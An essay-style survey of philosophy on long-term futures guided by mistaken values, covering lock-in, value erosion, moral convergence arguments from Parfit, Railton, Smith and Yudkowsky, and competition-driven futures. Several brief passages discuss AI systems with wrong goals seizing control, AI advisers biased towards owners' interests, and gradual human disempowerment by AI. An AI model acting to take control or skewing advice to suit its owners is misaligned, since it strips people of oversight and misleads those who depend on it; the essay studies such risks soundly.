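# Futures that serve the wrong values: value corruption, lock-in and the question of moral convergence

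## What it means for a surviving civilisation to serve the wrong values

A civilisation could avoid extinction, grow rich, settle other star systems and still achieve only a small part of the good it could, because its guiding values are mistaken. Philosophers who study the long-term future treat this as a problem distinct from extinction. They disagree about how likely it is and whether anyone alive today could do much to prevent it.

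In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they prefer. They are wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature on Earth has recovered. Suppose this society also runs digital beings, which are minds that exist as software. They have moral status, meaning that how their lives go matters for their own sake, but the law treats them as property. An owner starts one up for a task and shuts it down when the task ends. The digital beings don't suffer, and they like their work because their makers designed them to. Hardly anyone sees anything wrong with this.

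Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings, if they come to exist in large numbers, will far outnumber biological ones. Most of the lives in this society would then go much less well than they could have. On some moral views the situation is even worse, because shutting down such a mind may be a death, and owning one may be wrong however content it is. Granting digital beings full rights as a default is also risky, because a fast-growing digital population with the vote would soon control the society. Anyone who thinks there is something distinctively important about human values could regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

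The society could have gone wrong in several ways. Its members might falsely believe that only biological lives matter. They might know that digital minds matter too, but not care enough to act. They might agree that all minds matter but believe that software cannot have one, a belief that suits the software's owners and that AI advisers with biased training might encourage. Or a minority might hold the correct view but lose every vote. Only the first is strictly a mistake about values, but a civilisation serves whatever its decisions promote, and the digital beings fare the same in every case.

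### Where such futures stand among existential risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to drastically and permanently ruin its potential. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he divided such risks into four classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get. Humanity may die out before that point (human extinction), or survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation). It may reach maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and later lose them permanently (subsequent ruination).

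The society with the digital servants may count as a case of flawed realisation if its error is grave enough and cannot be corrected. If it had begun by treating digital beings well and permanently lost that concern centuries later, it would be a case of subsequent ruination. Permanence matters in both classes because a society that can still find and correct its mistake has only delayed the good it could do.

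Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future become fixed. The result may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He then divides dystopias by who wants them, a division described in an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ord gave another example when he discussed the book with Andy Fitch, a "world in chains" in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power and enslaves people. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it persists because what is rational for each person is bad for all of them together, as when everyone overuses a shared resource.

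In a desired dystopia most people are satisfied. The EA Forum entry takes its example from Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more to uploaded minds or AI agents, consciousness disappears along the way, and a highly sophisticated society ends up containing nobody whose welfare matters. The digital servants belong here too, since nobody in their world is organising a resistance.

It is less clear whether their world counts as a dystopia, because the EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of most value, and how much value is missing depends on one's moral theory. Classical utilitarians count only happiness and suffering. For them, a world in which everyone forever lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might qualify, because so much more was possible. People who give priority to preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in Bostrom's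 world without consciousness. Since the label can cover both Orwell's regime and universal First World comfort, it is not much help in comparing them, and recent work uses numbers to do so instead.

### Measuring the shortfall

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0, where extinction means that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. They give the value 1 to a best feasible future, one about as good as things could go with exceptional luck and effort. (More exactly, it stands at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed estimate of how the future might turn out.)

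Gambles define the values between 0 and 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who rates common-sense utopia at 0.3 should therefore be willing to give it up for a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction. People who find that trade appalling after thinking it through properly must rate common-sense utopia above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that low ratings for such pleasant futures are not intuitively obvious, but they ultimately defend them.

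They call a future "mostly-great" if it has more than 0.5 of the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has more than 0.9. The thresholds are only for convenience. Going from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses one, but is worth exactly as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

A moral view fits on the scale only if it ranks any two prospects and its rankings satisfy the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Many views that reject consequentialism (the doctrine that only outcomes determine whether an act is right) meet these conditions, but a view on which some futures are incomparable does not. The same future can score very differently on different views. A liberal who cares mainly about freedom and abundance might put common-sense utopia close to 1, while someone who thinks that value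 grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, and who counts the lives that billions of galaxies could hold, would put it barely above 0. How narrow the target is on the more plausible views is disputed.

The scale makes it possible to compare the loss from wrong values with the loss from extinction. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) starts from an identity:

expected value = (chance of surviving this century × expected value if we survive) + (chance of not surviving × expected value if we don't)

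If not surviving is worth roughly nothing, the second half drops out. What remains is a product of two factors, which Forethought calls Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F):

expected value ≈ S × F

This relies on two simplifications. First, Forethought assumes that present actions can't change humanity's odds of surviving the centuries after this one, so it treats those odds as a constant and leaves them out. Second, it counts as non-survival anything that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, including literal extinction. This broad definition is meant to cover futures in which AI systems with the wrong goals have seized control, which most people who worry about existential risk mean to include, even though such futures would probably not be worth exactly zero. By that standard the society with the digital servants has survived even if its value is only 0.01, so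 its whole loss appears in F.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example with numbers close to his own views, in which S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving those risks alone and making the surviving futures as good as feasible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to only 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

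This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that F is 0.1. If F were 0.9, the order would reverse, with ending the risk to survival gaining 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. Nobody has measured F, and estimates of it rest on disputed philosophical arguments. The example also compares complete solutions, neither of which is available. MacAskill himself thinks the strongest objection to prioritising F is that people may be unable to raise it.

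Multiplying S by F can also mislead when the two are correlated, because a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably in poor shape in other ways. Forethought gives the example of two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has an F of 0.19 and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world has an F of 0.01 and a 38 per cent risk. Average F is 0.10. Someone who learns that her work has averted a catastrophe should be 95 per cent confident that she lives in the badly run world, and should lower her estimate of F to 0.019. The model also assumes that F is positive. Anyone who expects the future to contain more bad than good would reach the opposite conclusion about the value of survival.

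### Four routes to a poor future

Writers on the subject describe four main ways in which F could end up low. In value lock-in, an event makes powerful actors' values very unlikely to move outside a much narrower range, which may exclude the best values. In value corruption, people's values change through a process they would not accept as a way of improving them. Value erosion happens when competition rewards those who give up what they care about, until little of it is left. Succession happens when artificial, extraterrestrial or heavily modified human minds take control, and their values differ deeply from those of present humans.

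These can combine, since a government might fix in place values that propaganda had already corrupted. Value drift is different from all of them. It is a neutral term for gradual change that nobody steers, which can make values better as easily as worse. "Alien values", the usual phrase for the values of successors of the fourth kind, is also neutral. It means values that are very different, whether good or bad.

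### What "wrong" can mean

Everything so far has depended on the assumption that values can be wrong, which philosophers dispute. MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true regardless of what anyone thinks. If realism is right, the society with the digital servants may be ignoring claims that those beings really have on it, and would then be wrong even if everyone who ever lived approved. A realist can also allow that careful reflection might miss the truth, as it has in other fields.

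Moral antirealists deny that there are any such mind-independent truths. One way to be an antirealist is to be a subjectivist, and hold that what is good, for a given judge, depends on that judge's own attitudes. (MacAskill notes that some philosophers count subjectivism as a modest kind of realism, since it lets moral claims be true. If moral truths have to be independent of attitudes, it belongs with antirealism.)

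In its simplest form, subjectivism makes right and wrong depend on each person's current attitudes. A person today who cares about digital minds can then correctly call the future society wrong, while one of its citizens can correctly call it right. They aren't contradicting each other, because they apply different standards. An awkward consequence is that any departure from my present values counts as a loss by my standard, even a change I would welcome if I understood the reasons for it.

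That is why many antirealists appeal instead to idealised values, which are the values someone would hold after reflecting under better conditions, with more knowledge and fewer errors. A person can be mistaken about her idealised values, just as she can be mistaken about which of two unread novels she would prefer. So an antirealist can say that a society has the wrong values, and can worry that she has them herself. MacAskill relies on this when he writes in realist language for simplicity. He suggests that antirealists can read references to the correct moral view as references to the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This substitution works even for antirealists who think that no moral claim is true, because it requires only that people have preferences and could reflect on them.

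The translation is not perfect, though. Suppose the citizens of the future society study digital minds with full information and are horrified at what they have been doing. Realists and antirealists can then agree that something went badly, because the society was wrong by its citizens' own idealised values. Now suppose the citizens reflect as well as anyone could and remain untroubled. A realist can still hold that they are in error. A present-day antirealist can call the society wrong by her own idealised values, and may mind just as much as the realist does, but she has to admit that it is not wrong by the citizens' idealised values and that no further fact settles the matter.

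Idealised values are always some particular person's, and they may differ between people. Even one person's might depend on the order in which she met the arguments, or on what counts as better conditions. An antirealist therefore has less reason than a realist to assume that there is a single set of values everyone should aim for, and MacAskill accepts that whether a reader leans towards realism or antirealism may affect how much agreement she expects in the future.

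Views about how likely such futures are differ on two questions. The first is which process will settle the values that guide the future: open inquiry, competition, an early decision by whoever holds power, influences that nobody chose, or the arrival of other minds. The second is whether that process tracks what is good, where "good" can mean either the moral truth or somebody's idealised values. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Someone might expect patient reflection to win out but doubt that it leads to any particular set of values. Someone else might expect a small group to fix the world's values permanently and not be alarmed, because she thinks the group will have found good ones first. The most hopeful position is right only if inquiry settles the values and leads to the truth, and people act on what they find.

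## The case that values will converge on moral truth

Optimists think that people who keep reasoning about ethics will end up with much the same values, that those values will be right, and that people will act on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It needs to happen only among people with power and under reasonably good conditions, in which nothing stops people from producing a very good future once most of them want one.

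Optimists need people to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, because nobody yet knows what the best future contains. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice gives money to the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch after learning that something else was better, she has this motivation. If she would still give to the poor, what she cares about is helping them.

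The target may be very narrow, but that alone doesn't make it hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping a lump of metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection has also hit narrow targets, without any engineer. Flight evolved more than once, and camera-like eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and in the ancestors of squid. If inquiry favours true moral beliefs in roughly the way that selection favours a working wing, people who start with very different moral views could still come to agree.

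### Arguments from moral truth

The British philosopher Derek Parfit was troubled by moral disagreement. He thought that if other people's moral views conflict with ours, and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right, we should doubt our view and perhaps doubt that anyone could be right. In the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011; reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he argued that the main moral theories disagree much less deeply than they seem to.

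Parfit began with the principle, inspired by Kant, that everyone ought to follow the rules whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the rules that would make things go best, judged impartially, if everyone accepted them. Some people would lose out under these rules, but Parfit argued that their personal reasons against the rules would never be decisive, so they could rationally choose them too. A worse set of rules would fail, because the people it burdened would have both personal and impartial reasons to refuse it. The Kantian principle therefore leads to the same rules that rule consequentialists recommend. Parfit argued that nobody could reasonably reject these rules either, which is the test that contractualists use. He concluded that Kantians, rule consequentialists and contractualists were climbing the same mountain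 from different sides.

Marius Baumann explains that Parfit wanted this result to support moral realism as well as to settle old disputes between theories. Parfit also tried the idea on a harder case, Nietzsche, who seems to have held that suffering can be good in itself. *Attitudes to suffering*, an article on Parfit's chapter about Nietzsche, describes Parfit as asking whether "in ideal conditions, we and Nietzsche would have agreed". Parfit suggested that Nietzsche called suffering good because he wanted to affirm everything that exists. If so, that wish may have distorted his judgement about pain.

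Applied to the future, the argument is:

1. Careful thinkers in the leading moral traditions are approaching the same principles.
2. The moral disagreements that remain come from ignorance of the facts, differences in concepts, or distorting influences.
3. People who keep inquiring will gradually get rid of these sources of disagreement.
4. If people agree once they have done so, the best explanation is that they have found something true.
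5. So people who keep inquiring will come to share true moral beliefs.

Parfit's argument doesn't start from any view about where moral beliefs come from, and evolution poses a problem here. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection shaped human values to favour reproduction, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched mind-independent moral facts. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept much of this and turn it to their advantage. Their starting point is Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who thought that reason supports both universal benevolence and the pursuit of one's own good, and who found no rational way to choose when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that evolution breaks the tie:

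1. A moral intuition deserves trust if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if no process indifferent to truth plausibly explains why people have it.
2. Natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their families, whether or not they ought to. Those intuitions fail the last test.
3. Selection does not explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Ancestors who acted on that belief would have left fewer descendants.
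4. The ability to reason does explain it. Reasoning evolved because it was useful in general, and it brought with it abilities that had no survival value, such as higher mathematics.
5. So people who reason well will keep their belief in impartial concern and lose confidence in egoism.

A later article with the same title as the 2012 paper draws a similar contrast by adding a point about personal identity. Egoists assume that there is a special link between me now and me in thirty years. If that assumption is false, much of the case for putting myself first fails.

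A different realist argument starts from what it is like to feel pleasure or pain. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism", compares pleasure with colour. Someone who attends to her experience of lemon yellow can tell that it is bright, and someone who attends to her experience of pleasure can tell, in the same way, that it is good. An optimist can build on this:

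1. A person who is having an experience is directly aware of what it is like.
2. The goodness of pleasure and the badness of agony are part of what they are like, so anyone who has these experiences can learn that pleasure is good and agony bad.
3. Nothing in the feeling's goodness depends on who has it. The same feeling is just as good in somebody else.
4. So any mind that can both feel and reason can learn that such experiences are good wherever they occur.

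This argument applies much more widely than one from shared human traditions. It would cover extraterrestrials and conscious AI systems, whatever their history, because each would have the evidence in its own experience. It also suggests how future people could settle questions that nobody can answer today. Computers might support a vast range of experiences that no one has ever had, and minds that could try them could compare them directly. Only realists can use the argument, though, because, as Forethought points out, on an antirealist view experiences have no shared and objective quality that indicates how valuable they are.

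### Arguments that need less than robust realism

Peter Railton defends a more modest kind of moral fact in "Moral Realism" (1986). He is a naturalist, meaning he thinks moral facts are ordinary facts of the kind the sciences study. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want it. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him worse. If he had full information about his body, he would want himself to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton extends this idea to moral rightness by considering everyone's interests together. Roughly, an arrangement is right if fully informed people would approve of it while giving equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.

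Railton then describes a mechanism that could push societies towards such arrangements. When a society ignores the interests of some group, it stores up discontent. The members of the group withhold cooperation, protest or revolt, and the resulting pressure tends to bring their interests into account. Nobody in this process has to be studying ethics. Railton claimed only that there is a tendency, which other forces can overwhelm, but it gives optimists a cause of moral improvement that operates even on people who don't care about moral truth. He and Parfit started a long way apart on the nature of moral facts. By the third volume of *On What Matters*, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also covered, Parfit had come to think that he, Railton and the expressivist Allan Gibbard nearly agreed. (Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes or plans.)

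Michael Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) concerns desires as well as beliefs, which would make it especially useful to optimists. His fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what correct deliberation adds: a vivid enough imagination, no errors about means and ends, no depression or apathy, and a concern that one's desires fit together and can be justified. Smith then argued along these lines:

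1. A person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it were she fully rational.
2. Reasons can't rest on the accident of what someone happens to want, because arbitrary facts of that kind carry no authority.
3. So there are reasons only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge.
4. Moral argument does tend to produce agreement. The best explanation is that the people arguing are closing in on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can reveal.
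5. So we can have some confidence that the desires of fully rational agents would converge.

People can still have different tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that someone who prefers wine has reason to visit a good wine bar, and that he would have the same reason if he shared her taste. Each person's preferences count as part of her circumstances, and people would converge on what to do in any given circumstances.

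Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) wrote that his attempt to show that such convergence would happen had failed. Two excellent philosophers might reflect with equal care, yet one might become a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. He found that he could not say which of them had reasoned from credible premises without already assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

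Smith now defends a narrower convergence, based on what it takes to be a good agent. On his account, an agent is a being that uses its beliefs to satisfy its desires, and an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. Its success is fragile if other agents, or its own later self, might undermine its abilities. Smith concludes that ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and fulfill desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. All possible ideal agents, and any community of them, would share these two desires, whatever else they wanted.

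Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked for much less in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one.

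His reason for hope is biological. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complex mental mechanism that depends on many genes can evolve only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of them. Humans should therefore share the basic design of their emotions and moral sense, however much their opinions vary. The argument doesn't extend to minds with a different origin. Yudkowsky has long maintained that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still want something that no human would value.

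### The argument from better minds

Many people who never think about metaethics find another argument persuasive. It rests on what people disagree about now, and on how much better future minds could be at sorting it out:

1. Much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.
2. Much of the rest comes from what Forethought calls transparent errors, mistakes in reasoning that the person who made them recognises as soon as someone points them out.
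3. Some questions resist all this because human brains are poorly suited to them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the thing at all.
4. Future minds will know more facts, make fewer errors and have far greater ability.
5. So future minds will agree about much that divides people today.

AI could greatly improve moral reasoning. Forethought thinks AI will very probably come to reason about ethics better than any human. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. If all the simulations reached the same conclusion, that person would have far better evidence for it than philosophers have had for their own conclusions.

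Optimists can also point out how little serious work people have done on ethics so far. Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet tell whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does. He thought high hopes were not irrational. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Michael Huemer treats the long movement towards liberal values as evidence that moral views are converging on the truth.

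Better reasoning won't help much if people would rather spend their resources on themselves, but optimists can argue that people will give away a larger share as they grow richer. Forethought describes this argument, which relies on diminishing returns to spending on oneself. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, while saving a second life does as much good as saving the first. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on herself grows with the logarithm of *c*, so that one more dollar adds 1/*c*, and each dollar she gives away adds a constant one-millionth. She will spend on herself until 1/*c* falls to one-millionth, at a million dollars, and give away the rest. With two million dollars she gives half, and with a billion she gives 99.9 per cent, although her altruism is no stronger. People with only a weak wish to do good could therefore devote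 most of a very rich civilisation's resources to it.

### What follows if the optimists are right

If the convergence is strong enough, it hardly matters who is in charge. Even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a future with most of its potential value. Given good conditions and good advisers, he would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and use his power to bring it about. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay held this view.

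If values will converge on moral truth, survival is most of what matters, because a civilisation that survived would probably do nearly as well as it could. Someone confident in this convergence should put most of her effort into keeping civilisation alive and able to reason, and worry less about which values it has now.

If any mind that can feel would find the same moral truth, a civilisation run by conscious AI systems might do nearly as well as one run by people. But if the agreement depends on a shared human design, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, humans or minds close to them have to stay in control.

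All of these hopes depend on a chain with four links:

1. There is a moral truth. An antirealist can substitute a single set of idealised values that people would share after reflection.
2. Future minds find it.
3. It motivates them once they have found it.
4. They have the power and the time to act on it.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each link given the ones before it. Someone who gives each link a 90 per cent chance should give the chain about 66 per cent, and someone who gives each 70 per cent should give it about 24 per cent. Parfit, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue mainly for the first two links. Smith's original argument would also have established the third, because rational agents would share desires as well as beliefs. None of these arguments establishes the fourth. People could come to know what is best and want it wholeheartedly, yet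 find that competition between them had determined the future or that someone had locked it in before they finished thinking.

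## The case that competition will decide which values survive

Farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should take it up. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease, so most people would probably have turned farming down if they could have chosen.

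Some writers expect competition to decide which values survive in much the same way, even if patient inquiry could lead to moral truth.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied. It leaves open whether the result is good. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that the result isn't good.

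Competition could produce an evolutionary future in two ways. In the first, some set of practices gains an advantage and nothing ever dislodges it. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers, and the Industrial Revolution later transformed those farming societies, but if technology eventually stops changing, no later revolution will transform the societies that dominate at that point. In the second, competition changes what people want, so even if a later generation can choose its future freely, it will choose by values that competition has already altered.

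Present experience seems to count against all this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and they could probably compete better with more of it. Constitutions and religions have kept particular features for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. Income per person is far above subsistence, but it can't grow forever if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, and a growing population could then push it back down. Technology has also changed so quickly that selection has had little time to weed out the practices that suit each stage badly, but it would have that time during a long technological standstill.

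### What competition might wear away

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. He described two scenarios in which intelligence and complexity survive but everything people care about disappears. In one, specialised programs replace conscious minds because they perform better, leaving a world without consciousness. In the other, uploaded minds do nothing but work. Jokes, friendship, games, art and love vanish because minds that spend their time on drab, repetitive tasks produce slightly more.

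Evolution produced jokes and art, and Bostrom thought they may have been useful partly as displays of abilities that are hard to fake. Minds that can inspect or test one another directly may have more efficient ways to show their abilities, so past usefulness does not guarantee that jokes and art will survive. He concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which ways of life have a competitive advantage.

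Assadi discusses a similar process in space, which the economist Robin Hanson analysed in 1998. Settlers who use a new star system only to launch more settlers outpace those who also use it for other things. Over time, goals other than expansion might disappear, much as whales lost their feet.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how bad a world would be if it were dominated by "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume. He thinks it could well be terrible, but he doubts that it would have to be mindless. The locusts would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, there would be a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Cooperation might survive among the strong because it is useful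 to them, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak.

Hanson expects something close to what the pessimists fear, but minds it less. In *On Evolved Values* (2021) he observes that natural selection has favoured creatures that leave many descendants. Yet it has given humans a jumble of habits and desires that used to produce descendants, rather than an explicit goal of having more. In varied and changing environments, a mind with an explicit goal should do better than one with a jumble. So, given enough further selection, our descendants should know that they value having more descendants. Hanson thinks this holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and that a world government that rationed reproduction would make little difference, since selection would then favour whoever was best at winning its approval.

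The only way out he sees is for a strong government over all of civilisation to stop evolution. That would work only until civilisation met aliens who had kept competing, and he worries that a society that stopped changing would slowly decay. He thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. In *Earth a status report* he accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. *The past and future of good and evil* also suggests that the fear of competition is left over from life in small foraging bands, where shared norms kept rival factions in check. That may explain the fear, but the fear could still be correct.

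Hanson later softened the prediction. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary trying to make a good impression. Evolved agents might know deep down that they want lasting influence while sincerely proclaiming other values, because proclaimed values show which allies they support. Different coalitions would then proclaim different values, as people do now. This is reassuring only if the proclaimed values affect what agents do. Hanson notes that the gap between proclaimed values and actions has to be smaller when others can monitor an agent's decisions closely, so a civilisation whose members can check each other's conduct might keep more of its proclaimed values than a secretive one.

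### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a more recent account that starts from ordinary incentives and doesn't require mind uploading or interstellar travel. Economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI can do these things more cheaply, a firm that replaces its staff gains on firms that don't, and a government that taxes automated industry and relies on automated security has less reason to keep its citizens content. Under these conditions, people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under, even without an AI rebellion or a single breakthrough.

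*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A long interruption would leave people with whatever bargaining power their labour still gave them.

Carlsmith agrees that human labour will be uncompetitive in the long run, but he distinguishes the labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' concern for their children directs it. In principle, AI systems could do all the world's work on behalf of human owners, who would receive the proceeds. Human values could therefore survive even if human workers can't compete, provided that people keep control of the systems that replace them. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe give reason to doubt that they would. Even if people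 did keep control, some owners' values might put them at a disadvantage against other owners.

### Escapes from competition

Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that succeed in competition but that nobody wants. States might form one voluntarily, or one state might conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from roughly 1 per cent to 15 per cent because it industrialised first. A similar jump by a country that started at 15 per cent could take it to something like 95 per cent, though rivals with nuclear weapons might still hold it off. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. Even if it broke up into competing states only after a million years, it would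 have ruled for a small fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. It might also be a tyranny, and an unusually secure one, since it could stagnate without being overtaken by a rival. AI systems whose goals never changed could help it keep one set of values in force indefinitely, which would end competition by lock-in.

Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the sea into fishing spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves. States have also coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

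Peaceful bargains are harder to reach when nobody can guarantee a promise. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60 to 40 and avoid the war, but the first country might then use its larger share to demand the rest. Assadi looks at technologies that could help, such as better lie detection, or robots that both sides build together to enforce a treaty. But both sides would have to trust what they had built. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection, and the winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

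Moral convergence would make coordination easier, since people who want the same things have less reason to race each other. So hopes based on inquiry and hopes based on coordination support each other, provided enough agreement comes before competition changes who is bargaining.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the people there could keep hunting and gathering however well farmers were doing elsewhere. Distance might protect people again in the far future, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other completely. But a society would have to survive, and keep its values, until then.

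Assadi assumes that competition will determine the future if all three conditions fail. This gives a lower bound, setting aside extinction and takeover by uncontrolled AI:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Someone who gives each of the three factors a probability of one half should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5 per cent likely. To lower that bound to 1 per cent, she could put each factor at about 22 per cent, which means being 78 per cent confident in each escape when the previous ones have failed. That is optimistic but not outlandish. The failures aren't independent, which may help. Strong defences are one of the things that would prevent world conquest, so a world that nobody has conquered is more likely to have them. These figures are only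 lower bounds, because a world government that could control competition might not do so, or might do it badly.

How far competitors can coordinate also depends on what they want. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave everybody worse off from contests in which one side's values give it an edge. Two powers in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. A power in space might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. If it wants galaxies in order to fill them with something, it would welcome an agreement to slow down. If it only wants to burn through galaxies as fast as possible, its neighbours have nothing to offer it. They could only stop such agents from arising or keep them weak, which would take the same kind of central control that people fear from a world government.

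### Christiano's case for patient altruists

In "Why might the future be good?" (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged the gloomy picture. He thought that selection does not inherently work against altruism. Imagine one power that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second took over every star. It will gather resources and defend itself as its rival does, and pursue happiness once its position is secure. Christiano later called this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a name Carlsmith also uses. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else.

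Christiano argued that the living world looks so much more selfish than that because animals don't work backwards from distant goals. They spread only if they have immediate drives that make them spread, so evolution favoured those drives. Humans plan better, but they don't reliably pass their values on to their children. Charitable foundations have the same problem, because they have to hire from the general population and their values drift towards those of their staff. Future minds that could plan over centuries and create successors who shared their values would have neither limitation. Selection would then favour those who care most about the long run, because they would save more and plan further ahead.

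The growth of wealth gives a simple model. Suppose everybody earns 5 per cent a year. A patient group that owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth spends 2 per cent of what it has each year, while everyone else spends 3 per cent. The group's wealth then grows at 3 per cent and the rest of the world's at 2 per cent. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99, and after *t* years it is

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

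The group owns half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which takes about 470 years, and more than 99 per cent after a thousand years. But it owns only about 1.6 per cent after 50 years and 2.6 per cent after a century, so anyone who watched for a lifetime would hardly notice its growth. The group also has to avoid confiscation, defeat and disloyal heirs for centuries before its patience makes it dominant.

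### Crawford's objections

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks Christiano's argument into three premises:

1. People who care most about the long-term future will have disproportionate influence over it.
2. On the whole, their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as he would judge them. (He guessed that a future guided by humanity's long-term interests might be ten times worse than one guided by his own values, but probably not a thousand times.)
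3. If people with such values have most of the influence, the future will be good.

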